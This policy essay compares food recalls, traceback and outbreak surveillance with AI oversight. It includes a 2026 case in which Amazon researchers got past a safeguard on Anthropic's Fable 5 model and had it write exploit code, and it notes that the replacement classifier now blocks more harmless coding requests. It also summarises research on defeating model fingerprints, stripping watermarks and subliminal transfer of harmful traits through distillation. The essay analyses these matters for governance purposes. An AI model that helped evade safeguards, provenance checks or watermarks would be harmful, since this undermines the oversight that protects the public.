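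Some AI executives have also asked for government power. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block a model if third-party assessment showed unacceptable risks of four specified kinds. Days later the government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, and Gyges (2026) argued in *Did Anthropic Ask For This?* that the company had directly asked for it. However, the order did not follow the process Amodei had described. That difference matters, since food inspectors' power to act works because they must point to a rule.

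In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American brokerages under a federal regulator. Companies would submit models up to thirty days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for releasing a model in the United States. The scheme would then be a form of product approval, whereas embedded assessors are more like plant inspectors. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style proposal that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had been involved in developing.

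In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept the form of the regulator but worry about the details. They warn that industry funding could recreate the conflict of interest that ruined trust in credit ratings. The regulator would hold secrets from every leading laboratory, making it a prime target for spies, and would see only what companies chose to show unless the law guaranteed access. They want money from outside the industry to pay for writing the safety standards, but would let companies pay for shared testing equipment.

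Compulsory fees are another possibility. National banks pay for their own federal supervision, but the regulator sets the fee, and a bank that dislikes its examiner can't withhold it. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and protect their access and independence.

Staffing AI inspections would be a different problem from the FDA's. Twenty examiners at each of six companies would total 120, a tiny fraction of the meat inspection workforce. But Nguyen and colleagues expect people who can test AI models properly to be the scarcest resource, and most such people already work for private companies.

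## Recall records and the 2026 withdrawal of two AI models

An inspector who finds contaminated food in a plant can keep it from leaving, but the company still has to recall what it has already shipped. Regulators have records of thousands of food recalls, including how long some took and how much food came back. The closest AI equivalent came in June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to switch off two models for all their users three days after release.

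### How a food recall runs

A recall usually begins when a company reports a problem, a government sample tests positive, or health officials connect several illnesses to one product. The company identifies which batches to pull and tells its direct customers, who remove the food from sale and warn the shops they supplied. Meanwhile, FDA scientists write a health hazard evaluation, which the agency uses to classify the recall. Class I means there is a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. Class II means any harm is likely to be temporary, or the chance of serious harm is remote. Class III means the food is unlikely to hurt anyone.

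FDA staff or state officials then contact the company's customers to confirm that they received the warning and acted on it. The agency also asks the company for a progress report every two to four weeks. It cannot require these reports, according to *The Food and Drug Administration's Food-Recall Process* (2017), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at HHS, the FDA's parent department.

### Who can order a recall

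FDA's *Annual Report on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority* sets out the steps the agency must take before it can order a recall under its 2011 power. The agency must first find a reasonable probability that the food is adulterated, or lacks a required allergen warning, and that it will cause serious harm or death. It must then give the company a chance to recall the food voluntarily. If the company refuses, the agency can order it to stop distribution and must offer a hearing within two days. It can order the recall itself only after that. Infant formula falls under a separate 1980 law.

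The Congressional Research Service's *Response to a Raw Dairy Toxic E. coli Outbreak* (2026) counts one mandatory recall order in fifteen years. FDA issued it in April 2018 against Triangle Pharmanaturals, which had refused to recall powdered kratom, a herbal supplement, after several of its products tested positive for *Salmonella*. FDA had begun the procedure twice in 2013, against a pet food maker and the supplement company USPlabs, but issued no order in either case. USPlabs recalled its product three days after receiving the formal letter, so the threat of an order can be enough to prompt a recall.

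The threat worked slowly on Raw Farm, a California dairy that sells unpasteurised milk and cheese. In March 2026 federal and state officials linked its products to nine *E. coli* infections, mostly in children under five. Seven of the eight patients investigators interviewed had consumed the brand. The company refused a recall for several weeks, citing 14,000 negative tests of its own, before agreeing to one "under protest" on 2 April. *Raw Farm E. coli Outbreak Ends* (Henderson, 2026) reported that the FDA never issued an order or explained why not. Members of Congress asked whether the health secretary's support for the company had influenced the agency. But the evidence was also less clear than for kratom, because the one cheese sample that tested positive carried a strain from a different outbreak.

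FSIS cannot order recalls, but it can withdraw its inspectors, detain a company's meat for up to 20 days, and ask the Justice Department to have a court seize it. There were 65 meat and poultry recalls in 2023, covering about four million pounds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Inspection of Meat, Poultry, and Egg Products*.

### How long recalls take

The inspector general's auditors examined 30 FDA recalls reported between 2012 and 2015. Companies took a median of 29 days, and an average of 57, to start a recall after the FDA learned that a product might be dangerous. A smoked salmon company acted within four days of hearing about positive samples. The supplement maker Nutrex took 303 days because it disputed that its product was illegal, and it gave out free samples for more than eight months of that time. The auditors picked these recalls partly for signs of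 delay, so the figures probably overstate how long an ordinary recall takes.

The FDA caused some of the delay. Its staff are supposed to report a planned recall to headquarters within about a day, but in these 30 cases they took 34 days on average. The agency can't order a recall until it has finished the health hazard evaluation. In the 12 recalls where the auditors could measure the timing, the evaluation came a median of 111 days after the first sign of trouble. Some staff thought they needed "water tight" evidence, although the statute requires only a reasonable probability. In one case the FDA knew about *Salmonella* in nut butters for 161 days before the manufacturer agreed to a recall, and at least 14 people fell ill. The FDA agreed that recalls had to start sooner and set up a team to speed up difficult cases.

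### How much food comes back

Companies usually recover less than half of the meat and poultry they recall. *Twenty-two years of U.S. meat and poultry product recalls* (2016) covers 1,515 recalls from 1994 to 2015, of which 71% were Class I. Records showed the amount recovered for 944 of the 1,515 recalls. In 12% of those, the company recovered nothing, and in the rest the median recovery was 29% of the recalled product.

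*Factors associated with recovery of meat products following recalls* (Seys, Sampedro and Hedberg, 2016) covers 172 recalls for toxin-producing *E. coli* between 2000 and 2012. Companies recovered about a third of the 84 million pounds involved, but in more than half the recalls they recovered either under 10% or over 90%. They recovered more when they had sold only to restaurants and institutions or in one or two states, and less when the meat had gone to shops across the country or had left the plant long before the recall. The companies report these amounts themselves, and nine reported recovering more than they had recalled.

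Recalls that followed illnesses recovered less than recalls that followed a positive test. By the time doctors have diagnosed enough patients to point to a product, many other customers have eaten it. Since 2013 FSIS has required plants to hold meat it is testing until the results arrive. This prevents many of the recalls that were easiest to complete, so the average recovery rate could fall even as the meat supply becomes safer.

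Recalls still prevent some illness. Seys and colleagues had earlier estimated that *E. coli* O157 recalls prevented 7,500 illnesses over eight years, or about 940 a year. Toxin-producing *E. coli* of all strains causes roughly 176,000 foodborne illnesses a year in the United States. *Assessment of Meat and Poultry Product Recalls Due to Salmonella Contamination* (2017) estimated that recalls following outbreaks prevented 19,000 illnesses between 2003 and 2012, and that other recalls prevented 8,300 between 2000 and 2012. The estimates of prevented illnesses come from simulations in which the researchers applied the rate of illness per pound eaten to the pounds recovered. This assumes that the recovered meat was as dangerous as the rest and that people would have eaten it.

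### What a recall costs the company

Thomsen and McKenzie (2001), in *Market Incentives for Safe Foods*, studied meat and poultry recalls from 1982 to 1998 using an event study, which compares a company's share price after an announcement with the price predicted from the wider market's movements. They found significant losses for shareholders when the hazard was serious and no sign of a loss when it was minor.

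Qi and Bovay (2026), in *New Evidence on the Effects of Food Safety Recalls on Stock Prices*, found that shares fell by 1.5% on average, relative to expectations, after Class I recalls from 2014 to 2024. The loss reached 2.5% for large recalls after 20 days and 4% for contamination after 30 days, while small recalls and labelling mistakes had no measurable effect. Two other statistical methods gave estimates in the same direction but of different sizes. For a company worth $10 billion, a 4% fall is $400 million, far more than the $1 million penalty that California can impose for a violation of its AI safety law. But only companies with traded shares face this loss, so a private dairy would not.

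### Recalled formula on the shelves

A company can recall a product quickly and still fail to get it off the shelves, because it relies on shops to remove it. ByHeart, an American maker of infant formula, began a recall on 8 November 2025 after babies who drank its powder developed botulism, and three days later extended it to all its products. In the following weeks, officials checked shops more than 4,000 times. FDA reported that they found recalled formula in over 175 places across 36 states, in one case more than three weeks after the recall began. Food Safety News' *FDA warns retailers who failed to pull recalled ByHeart formula* (2025) quotes the agency's complaint that one retailer had discounted the recalled cans in a promotion that began five days after the recall expanded. Several retailers had put returned cans back on the shelf.

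The outbreak made 48 babies ill in 17 states, some as early as 2023. All were hospitalized and none died, Newsday reported. The recall also did not remove the probable source. Investigators found the bacteria in a milk powder that ByHeart had bought. In the summer of 2026, four more babies developed botulism after drinking formula from another company, Nara Organics, and the bacteria from one of them matched the ByHeart outbreak. According to FDA's *Post-Outbreak Response Activities*, both companies' milk came from the same supplier and was dried by the same company, though the agency doesn't yet know where the contamination happened. Withdrawing one chatbot could similarly leave a fault in other companies' products built on the same model.

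### Closing a dominant supplier

Stopping production can also do harm when few other companies make the product. In September 2021 the FDA learned that a baby who had drunk formula from an Abbott plant in Sturgis, Michigan, had a *Cronobacter* infection, which can kill newborns. Inspectors entered the plant on 31 January 2022 and found cracks in the drying equipment, leaking water, and the bacteria on surfaces. Abbott stopped production and recalled its powder on 17 February. By then the FDA knew of four sick babies, two of whom had died, possibly because of the infection. In *Infant Formula Crisis*, his testimony to the Senate as head of the FDA, Califf (2022) said the agency had no definitive proof that the plant had caused the illnesses. Its tests of the formula were negative, and none of the strains from the plant matched the two patient samples it could compare.

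The plant made about a fifth of American formula (Ahmed, 2022, *U.S. Infant Formula Shortage and Supply and Trade Dynamics*). Four companies had about 87% of sales, and imports met only about 2% of demand. By the end of May, 74% of formula products were out of stock on one widely quoted measure. Califf cited another data firm's figure of nearly 80% in stock in mid-May, so estimates of the shortage varied widely by source. Parents made the shortage worse by buying ahead. In a survey of 178 families cited in the National Academies' *2022 Infant Formula Shortage and Response* (2024), a fifth had at least four weeks' supply at home.

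Abbott's size weakened the FDA's position. Some babies with rare metabolic disorders depended on formulas that Abbott made only at Sturgis, so the agency exempted those formulas from the recall and had an outside reviewer check the existing stock. Abbott then released it case by case. The FDA also negotiated a court-approved agreement with the company instead of fighting for an injunction, because the country needed the plant running again. Production restarted in early June, stopped because of a flood and resumed on 1 July.

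### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend software against attack. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards.

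Amazon researchers found a way past one of Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the weakness. Their report reached the government, and Amazon's chief executive raised concerns with the White House, according to the Wall Street Journal. At 5:21 pm in Washington on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to cut off access for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

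Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the order cited national security without giving details, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of the flaw. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the order. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

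On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls four days later, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new safeguard classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure doesn't show how well the system would resist a new technique. When the classifier blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. It also stops harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before, though Anthropic didn't say how much more often. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre examined the safeguards before and after the change and judged both versions extraordinarily strong. If they rated the old version that highly, it is harder to see why the model had to be withdrawn.

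Anthropic cut off its users the same evening, while the food companies in the inspector general's sample took a median of 29 days to begin a recall. A developer can also repair a model and put it back on the market, whereas a meat packer can cook some contaminated beef but has to destroy much of the rest.

### Did the withdrawal remove a hazard?

Anthropic objected that the order had removed very little risk. In its tests, less capable models such as Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7 found the same weaknesses, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. It also argued that applying this standard to all developers would essentially stop new frontier model releases, because nobody can make safeguards that resist every attack. The company ran these tests itself, but the government published no evidence against them when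 it issued the order.

A food company could not use this defense for peanut butter contaminated with *Salmonella*. The product would be recalled even if a rival's was contaminated too, because every bad jar can make someone ill. Advice on attacking software is different, since an attacker who can already get it from another model gains little from a second source. Anthropic's argument is therefore reasonable for a single case, but it could weaken a safety standard over time. Each developer could point to what its competitors already sell, and the accepted level of risk would rise as the weaker models improved, without any regulator deciding that the new level was safe.

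Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for flaws in safeguards, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score each flaw by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. It would serve roughly the same purpose as the FDA's three classes of food recall, and a government could use it to decide when to act. However, FDA scientists choose the class of a food recall, while the AI scale is so far a project of the companies whose products it would grade.

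### Users who lost access

Anthropic's customers had more alternatives than Abbott's because they could switch to an older Claude model or a competitor's model within days. But Greenberg Traurig warned that the order could interrupt sales platforms, coding tools and other products that use the models in the background, and that some of these products automatically adopt the newest model. The firm advised clients to check whether their contracts and testing rules allowed a substitute before moving work to it.

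Organisations defending important systems were more like the babies who needed special formula. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "baffling" because it cut off allied governments, many of which relied on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. The FDA had made an exception for metabolic formulas as part of its recall, but the government did not make one for defenders until two weeks into the shutdown, and then only for some American organisations.

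### The legal process

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) concludes that the order most likely rested on a 2018 export control law. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department had often sent such letters about selling chips to China, but never one that covered every foreign national in the world. Giving a foreign national in the United States access to controlled technology counts as an export, so the order could apply even inside Anthropic's own offices.

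The FDA would have had to meet a published standard of proof, offer the company a voluntary recall, hold a hearing within two days and tell the public what was wrong. Anthropic described an order that took effect immediately and came without specific reasons. Some secrecy makes sense, because publishing a working way to bypass safeguards would help attackers before the developer had fixed the problem. But the government could publish the standard for withdrawing a model without describing any particular flaw.

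Unexplained decisions also invite suspicion. The Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and some observers wondered whether the government was targeting the company. Congress, by contrast, had asked whether a friendly relationship had protected Raw Farm. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* argues that such improvised swings show the need for a stable regulatory system. The executive order signed ten days earlier had set up only a voluntary process, so the administration had no AI recall law to use. Some critics partly blamed Anthropic. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, attributed the withdrawal order to "ridiculous fear mongering" by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agreed that Anthropic had invited strict controls but said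 the order escalated the politicisation of AI.

Anthropic itself wanted any power to block models to come from a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### The EU's recall power

The EU already has such a statute in the AI Act. Article 93 lets the European Commission request that the developer of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, where that is "necessary and appropriate". The request is binding in practice, because a company that ignores it risks a fine. The Commission can also request milder steps, such as changes that reduce a serious risk, and it can first discuss the problem with the developer and make the company's commitments binding. The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, but it distinguishes them much as food law does. Withdrawal keeps a product from reaching new customers,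 while recall gets it back from existing ones or disables it.

The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, a month after Fable 5 returned. Developers of models that were already on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond, unless the case is urgent. That is slower than the FDA's two-day hearing, but a model that must be withdrawn the same evening would presumably count as urgent. "Necessary and appropriate" is also a vaguer test than the FDA's reasonable probability of serious harm, and the Commission will have to decide what it means case by case.

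### Models that nobody can call back

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening because the model ran only on computers that the company and its cloud partners controlled. Users kept whatever the model had already written, including code, but could not ask for more. No food company has this much control over what it has sold, and ByHeart's recall depended on thousands of shop managers reading a notice and clearing a shelf.

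The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall it by switching off access. The developer can delete the files from its own page and ask other sites to do the same, but copies already downloaded will keep working, and it usually has no list of who holds them. An order from the European Commission would have the same limit. If the developer publishes a safer version, anyone who prefers the old one can keep it. A hosted model becomes just as hard to recall if someone steals its parameters.

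A partial recall also helps much less for a model than for food. A company that recovers 29% of a batch of contaminated beef can prevent roughly 29% of the illnesses the batch would otherwise have caused. Even if a developer persuaded 99.9% of 100,000 downloaders to delete a model, 100 copies would remain, and any one could supply everyone who wanted it. Contaminated beef eventually spoils or gets eaten, so the danger ends even when the recall fails, but a model file lasts indefinitely and becomes less dangerous only as defenders fix the weaknesses it can exploit or as better models make it irrelevant.

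Some users value open-weight models because no one can recall them. After the June order, the French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau wrote that a country dependent on foreign technology "can be unplugged overnight". A ministry that runs its own copy of a model avoids that risk, but neither its government nor the developer can recall the model from others who hold copies. For open-weight models, a regulator would therefore have to rely on what developers do before release, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data.

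## Traceback exercises and outbreak surveillance

Officials can ask for a recall only once they know which food is making people ill, and the company can then recall only what it can find. This requires a way to notice that scattered patients have something in common, and records that connect a meal to its source.

### From one-step records to lot codes

Under the one-step rule, an investigator has to rebuild the supply chain one company at a time. The American version exempts farms and restaurants, the two ends of that chain, and doesn't require distributors to record lot numbers. If a distributor bought lettuce from three packers in one week and each packer bought from five farms, the records leave 15 farms as possible sources of one patient's lettuce. The investigator repeats the search for other patients and looks for a supplier that appears every time, a pattern the FDA calls convergence.

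The Food Traceability Rule, which the FDA issued under section 204 of the 2011 Food Safety Modernization Act, covers foods on a high-risk list. FDA's *FSMA Final Rule on Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* describes seven "critical tracking events": harvesting, cooling, first packing, landing fish, shipping, receiving, and transformation, which includes mixing and repacking. At each event a company must record "key data elements", such as the type and quantity of food, the place and the date.

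A traceability lot code links these records. The company that first packs the lettuce gives the lot a code, and every later company must keep that code in its records. A distributor that only ships the lettuce may not replace the code. A processor that shreds several lots together assigns a new code and records the codes of the lots that went in. Companies must give the FDA their records within 24 hours of a request, or within another reasonable time the agency agrees to, and most must supply a sortable spreadsheet during an outbreak. If the restaurant's box has a lot code, investigators can narrow the 15 candidate farms in the example to the one or few that supplied that lot.

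No company has yet had to comply with the FDA's food traceability rule. Congress wanted a proposal by January 2013. The FDA missed that deadline, the Center for Food Safety sued, and a federal court ordered the agency to propose a rule by September 2020, as Food Safety Magazine's *FDA Delays FSMA 204 Traceability Rule Compliance Date by 30 Months* recounts. The final rule of 2022 set a compliance date of 20 January 2026. FDA's *Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods*, published in August 2025, proposed moving the date to 20 July 2028 because companies might need more time. Congress then barred the agency from enforcing the rule before that day.

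The same provision, section 780 of the agriculture funding act, directs the FDA to find "additional flexibilities" in lot-level tracking. Marler (2026), in *The Traceability Rule dies or lives on Dec. 11*, argues that this could make the rule ineffective, because the lot code is the only part that shortens a traceback. Marler, a lawyer who represents people with food poisoning, has an interest in better records. He writes that the FDA had already changed the date by regulation, but the agency's page lists only a proposal. If the page is right, only the enforcement ban keeps the date at 2028.

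Temporary government funding runs out on 11 December 2026, and the next funding bill will determine whether section 780 continues. According to *The food Traceability Rule has been law since 2022* (Marler, 2026), the FDA held public meetings on lot-level tracking in June and November and is taking comments until 6 December. It has also drafted guidance that would reduce some companies' duties, according to *FDA meeting seeks to gather input on exemptions from Food Traceability Rule* (Beach, 2026).

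### Kung pao meals and a packet of mangoes

Section 204 also required the FDA to run trials of product tracing, and the agency gave the job to the Institute of Food Technologists. The institute's 2012 report, *Pilot Projects for Improving Product Tracing along the Food Supply System*, describes one exercise with tomatoes and another with frozen kung pao meals, which contained chicken, peanut products and red pepper spice. The institute's staff tried to trace the food through records that companies submitted. The records used different terms, numbering systems and formats, and some were hard to read, so staff sometimes had to ask a company for an explanation before starting the analysis. But most participants already had many of the tools they needed, so the institute recommended standard events and data elements, which the FDA later made the core of its rule.

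In 2016 Frank Yiannas, then Walmart's head of food safety, gave his staff a packet of sliced mangoes and asked where the fruit had come from. They took six days, 18 hours and 26 minutes to find out. Walmart then built a tracing system with IBM on a blockchain, a shared database whose past entries no single participant can secretly change. The company says the same search then took 2.2 seconds.

That figure measures a database lookup. The farm, the packing house and the shippers had already entered their records, and Walmart started with the packet in hand. An ordinary shared database would probably have been about as fast, since the gain came from persuading every company in the chain to record the same codes. Drills like this help find suppliers who can't answer or whose records don't match. But they start from a known product, while outbreak investigators first have to identify the product.

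### The lettuce outbreak of 2026

In the summer of 2026, *Cyclospora*, a parasite that causes weeks of diarrhoea, spread on iceberg lettuce. CDC's *Investigation Update* (2026) dates the first linked illnesses to 14 June. By 13 July states had reported more than 400, and by 16 July the count was 1,644 in five states. Michigan officials had collected meal details for 190 patients who had eaten at Taco Bell, and 90% of them had eaten iceberg lettuce. The restaurants' supply records led investigators to one processor, Taylor Farms de Mexico, which recalled its lettuce on 17 July.

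The final count was 12,883 confirmed infections, with at least 570 people hospitalized and two deaths. At the peak, before the recall, more than 1,000 people were infected in a single day, so stopping the lettuce even one day earlier could have spared many of them. The national total for the season was almost 20,000 confirmed patients in September (Beach, 2026, *CDC reporting almost 20,000 confirmed patients in Cyclospora outbreak*), but it includes infections from other sources.

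Marler, whose firm represents many of the patients, attributes much of the delay to missing lot codes between the packer and the restaurant. *Coalition wants Congress to rescind delay of food traceability rule* (Beach, 2026) reports that the Safe Food Coalition, an advocacy group, also cited the outbreak in August when it asked Congress to end the delay to the rule. The public record doesn't show how much time the codes would have saved. FDA's *Investigation of Multistate Outbreak of Cyclospora Illnesses* (2026) gives the date the records converged but not the date the search began. Some of the delay came before the search, because patients first had to develop symptoms, see a doctor, take the right test and be interviewed. CDC says it can take six weeks to link a case to an outbreak.

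Lot codes might have done more to show how far the contamination extended. The FDA confirmed shipments of the recalled lettuce only from 29 June, two weeks after the first linked illnesses, so earlier lots were probably contaminated too. The FDA announced on 18 July that a lettuce sample had tested positive, but withdrew the result the next day as a false positive, which left interviews and shipping records as the main evidence.

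### PulseNet and whole-genome sequencing

For many bacteria, laboratories can spot an outbreak before anyone suspects a food. PulseNet, a network of American public health laboratories, compares the DNA of bacteria from different patients. It started in 1996 with ten laboratories and one germ, *E. coli* O157 (Swaminathan, Barrett and colleagues, 2001, *PulseNet*). The network now has at least one laboratory in every state and more than a million DNA fingerprints, according to CDC's *PulseNet*.

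For its first two decades the network mostly used a method that cuts bacterial DNA into pieces and sorts them by size, producing a pattern of bands. Unrelated strains sometimes had the same pattern. Whole-genome sequencing, which became the network's standard method in 2019, reads nearly all of the bacterium's DNA, usually several million letters. If samples from patients in Ohio and Oregon differ by only a few letters, the bacteria probably share a recent ancestor, and the patients may have eaten the same food. Investigators then ask them what they ate. *Cyclospora* is harder to study this way, and CDC relied on a method that compares selected genetic markers.

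Iowa's response to a 2018 outbreak shows how quickly a good signal can lead to action. On 5 February, laboratory staff noticed a rise in samples sent for *Salmonella* testing, and sequencing showed that the bacteria were related. Interviews and food tests pointed to prepackaged chicken salad from one grocery chain. *Public Health Response to Multistate Salmonella Typhimurium Outbreak* reports that the chain had removed the salad from its Iowa stores by 9 February. PulseNet eventually linked 265 patients in eight states to the outbreak. Tracing the salad was simple because one chain had sold it.

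Robert Scharff of Ohio State University, Craig Hedberg of the University of Minnesota and colleagues estimated how much illness PulseNet prevents. They compared states using case reports from 1994 to 2009, since states had joined at different times and tested with different intensity. Their conservative estimate, reported in Food Safety News' *Researchers say PulseNet reaches far beyond outbreak control* (2016), is that PulseNet prevents 266,522 *Salmonella* illnesses, 9,489 *E. coli* illnesses and 56 *Listeria* illnesses each year, saving $507 million in medical costs and lost work.

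Faster recalls accounted for little of this. The researchers estimated separately that recalls prevented 16,994 *Salmonella* and 2,819 *E. coli* illnesses a year, as Ohio State University reported. The range for *Salmonella* was 3,750 to 33,021, according to Healio (2016). The two estimates add up to about 7% of the larger figure, so most of the benefit would come from companies improving food safety because outbreaks can now be traced to them, or from what regulators learn about the causes. That part of the estimate is harder to check because states that joined early may have improved food safety in other ways. The national *Salmonella* rate also rose slightly between 1997 and 2009, so the estimate can be right only if the rate would otherwise have risen much more. CDC runs the network and funded the study.

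Estimates for sequencing alone are smaller. *An economic evaluation of the Whole Genome Sequencing source tracking program* estimates that sequencing prevented about 210 *Listeria* illnesses a year by 2019, a 13% reduction, and about 19,800 *Salmonella* illnesses, a 1.5% reduction. Laboratories had sequenced a larger share of *Listeria* cases than *Salmonella* cases by then, which suggests that the size of the reduction depends a good deal on coverage.

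### Cuts to federal surveillance since 2025

Since July 2025, CDC has required FoodNet, a programme in which health officials in ten states contact laboratories to count infections, to report on only two germs, *Salmonella* and toxin-producing *E. coli*. Reporting on the other six, including *Listeria* and *Cyclospora*, is now optional. KFF Health News' *Cyclospora Boosts Fears That Worse Foodborne Outbreaks Are Ahead* quotes specialists who fear that officials will now miss outbreaks. The health department denies this. According to CDC's *About FoodNet*, the programme was never designed to detect outbreaks, other systems still track these infections, and PulseNet's methods have not changed.

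CDC has the stronger argument here. Michigan, which reported the most *Cyclospora* cases in 2026, was never one of FoodNet's ten states, so the change cannot have slowed detection there. But it does make long-term trends harder to measure. Louis and colleagues take the country's long-term infection rates from FoodNet, and states may now choose whether to send it their *Campylobacter* and *Listeria* data. Researchers in 2030 will therefore have a weaker baseline for judging whether the traceability rule reduced *Listeria* infections.

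Staff cuts are more likely to slow investigations. The FDA has lost 3,500 jobs, though the department says the cuts spared its investigators, and state health departments have lost federal money. In Washtenaw County, Michigan, nurses had already left immunisation work to handle measles. They then spent hours on the phone with hundreds of *Cyclospora* patients, going through old takeaway receipts and bank statements. Investigators need these interviews even when food has lot codes, because they must learn which restaurant to ask.

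### Counterparts for AI

An AI traceback would start with a harmful answer or action and work back to the product, the model and the data behind it. Each record in the food chain has a rough counterpart in AI.

| Food | AI | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest record | Record of training data | The developer, which rarely publishes all of it |
| Lot code | Exact model version | Whoever runs the model, if they log it |
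| Shipping record | List of products built on the model | The developer for hosted models, and usually nobody for downloaded ones |
| Package label | Mark on an output | Whoever generated the output |
| Carrier's name | Identifier for an AI agent | The company that runs the agent |
| Patient's test report | Incident report | Scattered among regulators, companies and volunteer databases |

**Training data records.** The EU has required developers to publish a summary of their training data since August 2025, but a summary can't show which document led to a bad answer. For the few models whose data is public, a search closer to Walmart's is possible. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that takes a model's answer and finds passages with identical wording among trillions of training tokens, usually within seconds. As with the mangoes, the speed depends on complete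 records. A match shows only where the words appear, and the model might have given the same answer without that document.

Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs, can pass on a fault that nobody can see in the data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed a model to love owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before. Harmful tendencies also spread this way, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations. The effect disappeared when the two models came from different base models. An inspector checking the training data would have found only numbers, so the useful entry in the training records is the name and version of the model that generated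 them.

**Model versions.** A developer can compute a hash, a short code derived from every byte of a model file. An exact copy has the same hash, but compressing the file or fine-tuning the model (training it further for a particular purpose) produces a completely different one. Tracing the changed model to its original then depends on what the person who changed it wrote down. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models on the sharing site Hugging Face and found that documentation tended to get shorter from parent to descendant and that licences often changed in ways the parent's terms forbade.

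Investigators can partly reconstruct a missing link, much as PulseNet infers a common source. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena tested whether two models gave the same answers to a set of prompts more often than unrelated models do. Across more than 600 models, the method found 80% to 90% of the derived ones, and 90% to 95% of those it flagged were derived. The largest had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. Deliberate concealment is harder to overcome. Developers can train secret question-and-answer pairs into a model as a fingerprint, but in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery and colleagues defeated all ten schemes they attacked while keeping the models useful.

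*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes one way to mark text. At each word, a secret key splits the vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves, and the model slightly favours green words. Unmarked text of *T* words should contain about *T*/2 green words, so a detector counts the green words *g* and computes *z* = (*g* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4). If 140 of 200 words are green, *z* is 5.7, and fewer than one in 100 million unmarked texts would score that high by chance. If a user rewrites the passage and the count falls to 110, *z* is 1.4, and about one in 13 unmarked texts would score at least that high.

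A text watermark survives copying but not thorough editing. It is weaker still in open-weight models, because whoever runs the model controls how it picks words and can leave the watermark out. Developers have tried training the watermark into the model itself. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) tested such methods in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* and found that none survived common changes such as fine-tuning, merging and compression.

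A model distilled from another model's watermarked text can inherit the watermark by accident. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) could detect that a model had learned from watermarked text even when only 5% of its training text was watermarked. But in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed the inherited watermark by paraphrasing the training text or correcting the finished model's word choices. Watermarks could therefore expose careless copying, but probably not copying by someone determined to hide it.

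Images and videos can carry signed metadata showing which tool made them, but websites often strip it out. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with such metadata to eight social platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign that the video was not real.

**Identifiers for agents.** An agent that visits a website can announce its name, but any program can copy that text. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer and colleagues, 2026) covered 30 agents and found that only seven published stable details that a website could use to verify them. A cryptographic signature would be much harder to forge, but it would identify only the company that holds the key. An investigator would have to ask that company which model the agent was using at the time. An agent built to do harm could also omit the signature.

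US state laws and the EU's AI Act require large developers to report certain serious incidents. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that two Commerce Department bodies that might collect such reports, the export control bureau and the AI testing centre, have no mandate to require them. He proposes a government clearinghouse that would begin with voluntary reports in a standard format, look for problems common to several companies, and send each report to a team responsible for responding. Companies could then be warned about a method that got past another company's safeguards.

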